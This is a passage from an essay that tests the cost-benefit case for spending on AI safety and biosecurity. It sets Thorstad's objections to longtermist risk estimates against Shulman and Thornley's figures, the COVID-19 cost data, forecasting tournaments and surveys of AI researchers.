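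Thorstad calls a related pattern the "regression to the inscrutable". As critics answer the arguments about one risk, attention moves to others that are harder to inspect. He also discusses this in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical. The pattern has a possible innocent explanation, since new technologies may be the most dangerous and also have the shortest record. But it still creates a problem for Thornley's defense. Suppose researchers make unbiased guesses about twenty risks and then concentrate on the few with the highest numbers. Those few will tend to be overestimates, because a guess that is too high is more likely to make the list. AI and engineered pandemics are near the top of Ord's list.

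Nuclear war has a longer record, including several near-misses. The parts of *Exaggerating the risks* that Thorstad published through 2024 cover climate, AI and biology but not nuclear weapons, so his arguments there do not challenge the 5% figure for nuclear war.

### The dispute over "nontrivial" probability

Longtermists answer demands for better evidence by appealing to expected value. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so a critic has to show that the longtermist's scenario is vanishingly unlikely, not merely unproven. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, the expected number is still 10^48.

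Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". His first objection is that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give it a probability below 10^-100. Most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because countless such claims compete and they cannot all be true. A longtermist who assigns one of them a probability of 1% therefore has to argue for that figure.

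His second objection is that each use of the move multiplies the expected value by another small number. A longtermist may use it to defend the time of perils, then a huge future population, then a disputed theory of how to handle tiny probabilities. Thorstad's strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes", is to raise many objections that each remove some orders of magnitude, until the longtermist advantage is gone.

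Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was making a point about how expected value works and had used the 1% only as an illustration. He complained that Thorstad's published paper had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it. He also did not think the carols scenario was remotely as credible. Yetter-Chappell is right that an inconclusive case can still justify a probability large enough to matter. But this does not settle what the probability should be, and Thorstad's demand for evidence on that question is reasonable.

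The gambit works much less well when only present lives are at stake, because the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package is at most about 20 times its cost, while longtermist estimates may exceed the cost by dozens of orders of magnitude. Suppose the package has a 1% chance of reducing risk by as much as they assume, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its benefit-cost ratio then falls from 1.6 to 0.016 in the cautious case and from 20 to 0.2 in the preferred case, so it fails in both. To break even, the chance would have to be about 62% in the cautious case or 5% in the preferred one.

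Restricting the case to present lives also protects it from some of Thorstad's objections. The chapter does not depend on a long chain of claims about the distant future or on extremely small probabilities. Some philosophers would ignore chances below a threshold, but the highest threshold Thorstad mentions is about 1 in 100,000, and the cautious case assumes a reduction of 1 in 1,000, which is well above it.

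Whether a moderate probability is justified depends only partly on the baseline risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a forum post written in a personal capacity by someone at the Forecasting Research Institute, concludes that even quite low risk forecasts imply high spending, provided that sufficiently cost-effective measures exist. Thorstad disputes that condition too. He considers the longtermist claim that AI and biological risks "can be tractably reduced" poorly supported, and Shulman and Thornley's thousand worlds rely on that claim.

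Thorstad does not give his own risk estimates in his papers. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he leaves them out because his arguments would not adequately support them and because academic readers prefer to make up their own minds. That is reasonable in a philosophy paper, but a government deciding whether to spend $400 billion cannot calculate the expected benefit from a verdict of "inconclusive". Officials who reject Ord's numbers would have to choose others, and they would need evidence for a very low number as well as for a high one.

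## How far lower risk estimates change the result

Shulman and Thornley directly assume that the package lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points in the cautious case and 0.5 in the preferred case. The effect of a lower baseline is easier to see if we write this fall as the baseline risk times the share of it that the package removes. Their baseline is 1.85% for the decade, so the package removes about 5.4% of the risk in the cautious case and about 27% in the preferred case.

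If those shares stay fixed, the benefit shrinks in proportion to the baseline. The first row below is Shulman and Thornley's result. The other rows, which are not theirs, lower only the baseline.

| Baseline risk this decade | Benefit-cost ratio, cautious case | Benefit-cost ratio, preferred case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.85% | 1.6 | 20 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Divided by 20 | 0.08 | 1 |
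| Divided by 100 | 0.016 | 0.2 |

The cautious case fails if the baseline risk is below about 1.15% a decade, so reducing Ord's estimates by 40% is enough to defeat it. The preferred case holds down to about 0.09% a decade, or a little under 1% a century. Much of this difference comes from assuming that the package removes 27% of the risk. If it removes only 5.4%, with the preferred values for a life and the discount rate unchanged, the benefit-cost ratio is about 4, and dividing the baseline by 4 lowers that ratio to about 1.

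It is a guess that the package would remove the same share of the risk if the risk were lower. If the risk is low because most engineered pathogens would be easy to contain, the few that remained dangerous would be the hardest to stop, and the package might remove a smaller share. That reason for lowering the share doesn't apply if the risk is low because few people want to release a pathogen.

### AI and biosecurity separately

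With the cautious values, the $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. To break even, the roughly $300 billion for biosecurity has to lower it by about 0.046 percentage points, or 1 in 2,200. The next table shows how the share of each risk that the spending has to remove grows as we lower Ord's risk estimates.

| Ord's estimate for each risk | AI ($10 billion) | Engineered pandemics ($300 billion) |
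| --- | --- | --- |
| As he states it | 0.15% | 15% |
| Divided by 2 | 0.3% | 31% |
| Divided by 10 | 1.5% | more than all of it |
| Divided by 20 | 3% | more than all of it |
| Divided by 100 | 15% | more than all of it |

Thorstad's objection is much more damaging to the case for the biosecurity budget than to the case for the AI budget. If the true risk of an engineered pandemic is less than about 15% of Ord's figure, the biosecurity measures can't pay for themselves by preventing global catastrophes, even if they eliminate the risk. On the preferred values, that limit falls to about 6%. The AI budget could still pay for itself if Ord's estimate were cut a hundredfold, provided the money removed about a seventh of the remaining risk.

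But a low break-even point doesn't show that the money would achieve anything. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety as a promising step. Their AI budget is 500 times that, and would have to fund much weaker projects than the first grants. Some of the money might also go to research that AI companies would have funded anyway.

The spending could also increase the risk. Research that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them more useful, so companies might deploy them sooner. A program with a 5% chance of removing 5% of the AI risk removes 0.25% of it in expectation, which easily passes a cost-benefit test on Ord's estimate. But if the program has an equal chance of adding 5%, its expected benefit is zero, whatever the baseline risk. So for AI, Thorstad's doubt about whether anyone can reliably reduce the risk matters more than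 his doubt about its size.

### The argument from COVID-19

Shulman and Thornley also have a fallback argument for biosecurity spending that doesn't rely on forecasts of unprecedented events. They cite an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Reducing that risk by a fifth, to 0.8%, would be worth $32 billion a year, and the biosecurity measures cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think the measures could easily reduce the risk by that much.

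The measures pass a cost-benefit test only narrowly. On these numbers, they have to remove 19% of the risk to break even, and if they remove 10%, the benefits are worth about half the cost. New vaccines and a new monitoring network also take time to build. If the measures did nothing for the first three years, they would have to remove about 27% of the risk in each of the other seven to break even.

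The rate of one a century, or 1% a year, is estimated from very few events, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The measures would have to remove 37% of the risk if the rate is 0.5% a year, but only 9% if it is 2%.

Two other considerations strengthen Shulman and Thornley's case. Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. Valuing the additional deaths at $7 million each adds about $4 trillion to the cost, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. Counting years of life instead would add less, because most of those who died were old. Vaccines and protective equipment also reduce the damage from pandemics that do happen, and reducing it by a fifth is worth as much as preventing one pandemic in five.

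Ord's point about averages also applies here. The Nucleic Acid Observatory costs about $12 billion a year, so it would have to remove nearly 8% of the COVID-scale risk by itself to justify its cost. It would mainly provide early warning. In 2020 the US had weeks of warning from China and still suffered enormous losses, so it isn't obvious that a few more weeks would have been worth that much. The observatory makes more sense against a pathogen that spreads undetected for months, but the fallback was supposed to avoid relying on such speculative threats.

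Still, this is Shulman and Thornley's best answer to Thorstad on biosecurity. If protection against pandemics like COVID-19 justifies the whole biosecurity budget, the remaining $20 billion in the package needs to lower the risk of global catastrophe by only 0.003 points. If it justifies half the biosecurity budget, the other $150 billion has to remove about 8% of the engineered-pandemic risk implied by Ord's estimate, instead of 15%. The drawback is that most of the package becomes an ordinary public health program, which people could support without any view about catastrophes that kill billions.

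### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

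The groups were further apart on particular risks. In the results that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. Debate did little to settle such differences. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

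The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares their answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with earlier ones.

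| Who answered | Event | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |

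None of these events meets Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe, which requires 5 billion deaths. But the panel's forecasts can still test the AI budget, because the panel also gave figures for earlier dates. With slow progress, it put the risk at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, and with rapid progress at 1% and 5%. If the risk between 2030 and 2050 accrues evenly, the chance by the end of 2035 is about 0.3% in the slow scenario and 2% in the rapid one. Suppose each catastrophe kills only 10% of Americans, the least it could kill if Americans are as exposed as everyone else. On the cautious values, the $10 billion then breaks even if it removes about 1/36 of the risk in the slow scenario or 1/230 in the rapid one. If the skeptics' 0.12% is instead spread evenly to 2100 and treated as a risk of 5 billion deaths, the money still has to remove only about a tenth of the risk.

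The median panelist attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Even the lower figure is about ten times AI's share of the package's cost.

Forecasts about engineered pathogens are scarcer. Shulman and Thornley use the forecasting site Metaculus to derive a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. They also cite a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimates were 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people and 2% for one that causes extinction. If the Metaculus figure is right and each pandemic kills just 10% of Americans, the biosecurity budget has to remove about a quarter of the risk to pass the cost-benefit test on the cautious values, compared with 15% on Ord's estimate.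 The superforecasters' 0.01% covers only extinction, but a reader who trusts it will probably also put the risk of 5 billion deaths well below 3%.

The survey of AI researchers was run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the question in the table. Their mean answer was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), more than three times the median. Expected benefits rise in proportion to the probability, so an official who gave every respondent equal weight would use the mean. But a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, and the question also covers disempowerment that kills nobody.

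Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a similar question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. They attribute the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

Small changes in the wording of a question can matter as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two questions put to researchers about when AI could do human work. One was about the full automation of labor, and the other was about machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The median dates differed by more than 69 years. The same researchers' probabilities of extinction are probably not much more stable.

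Newer surveys suggest growing concern but don't provide a better estimate of the risk. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but a researcher could favor that whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 30%.

### The record since 2022

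The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. That gives an official no reason to prefer one group's risk estimates. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it hopes to learn by 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk.

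Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, but by less than superforecasters and the public had. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is on the institute's panel, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

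The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by AI agents.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other benchmarks, though it was about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd notes that forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were also right.

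This record is evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe only to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. The 2026 panel put the risk from AI this century at 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. Someone who accepts both figures, ignores the scenarios in between, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should double their estimate, from 4% to 8%. But a superforecaster may have given a low number for other reasons, such as a belief that killing 10% of humanity is very difficult or that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first. Benchmark scores don't test either belief. They also don't test the panel's 10% risk estimate, which could be far too high even if the rapid scenario comes true.

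The record is more relevant to Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, and added computing power may improve AI less than it used to, but so far neither has slowed AI progress as much as most forecasters expected. His point about bottlenecks fits the record better, since AI has had almost no effect on GDP and employment.

But his main target was growth that accelerates because AI improves itself, which fast progress alone doesn't establish. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that AI systems might eventually improve themselves repeatedly, but disagreed about when, and those in universities were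 more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers see unreleased systems first, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building.
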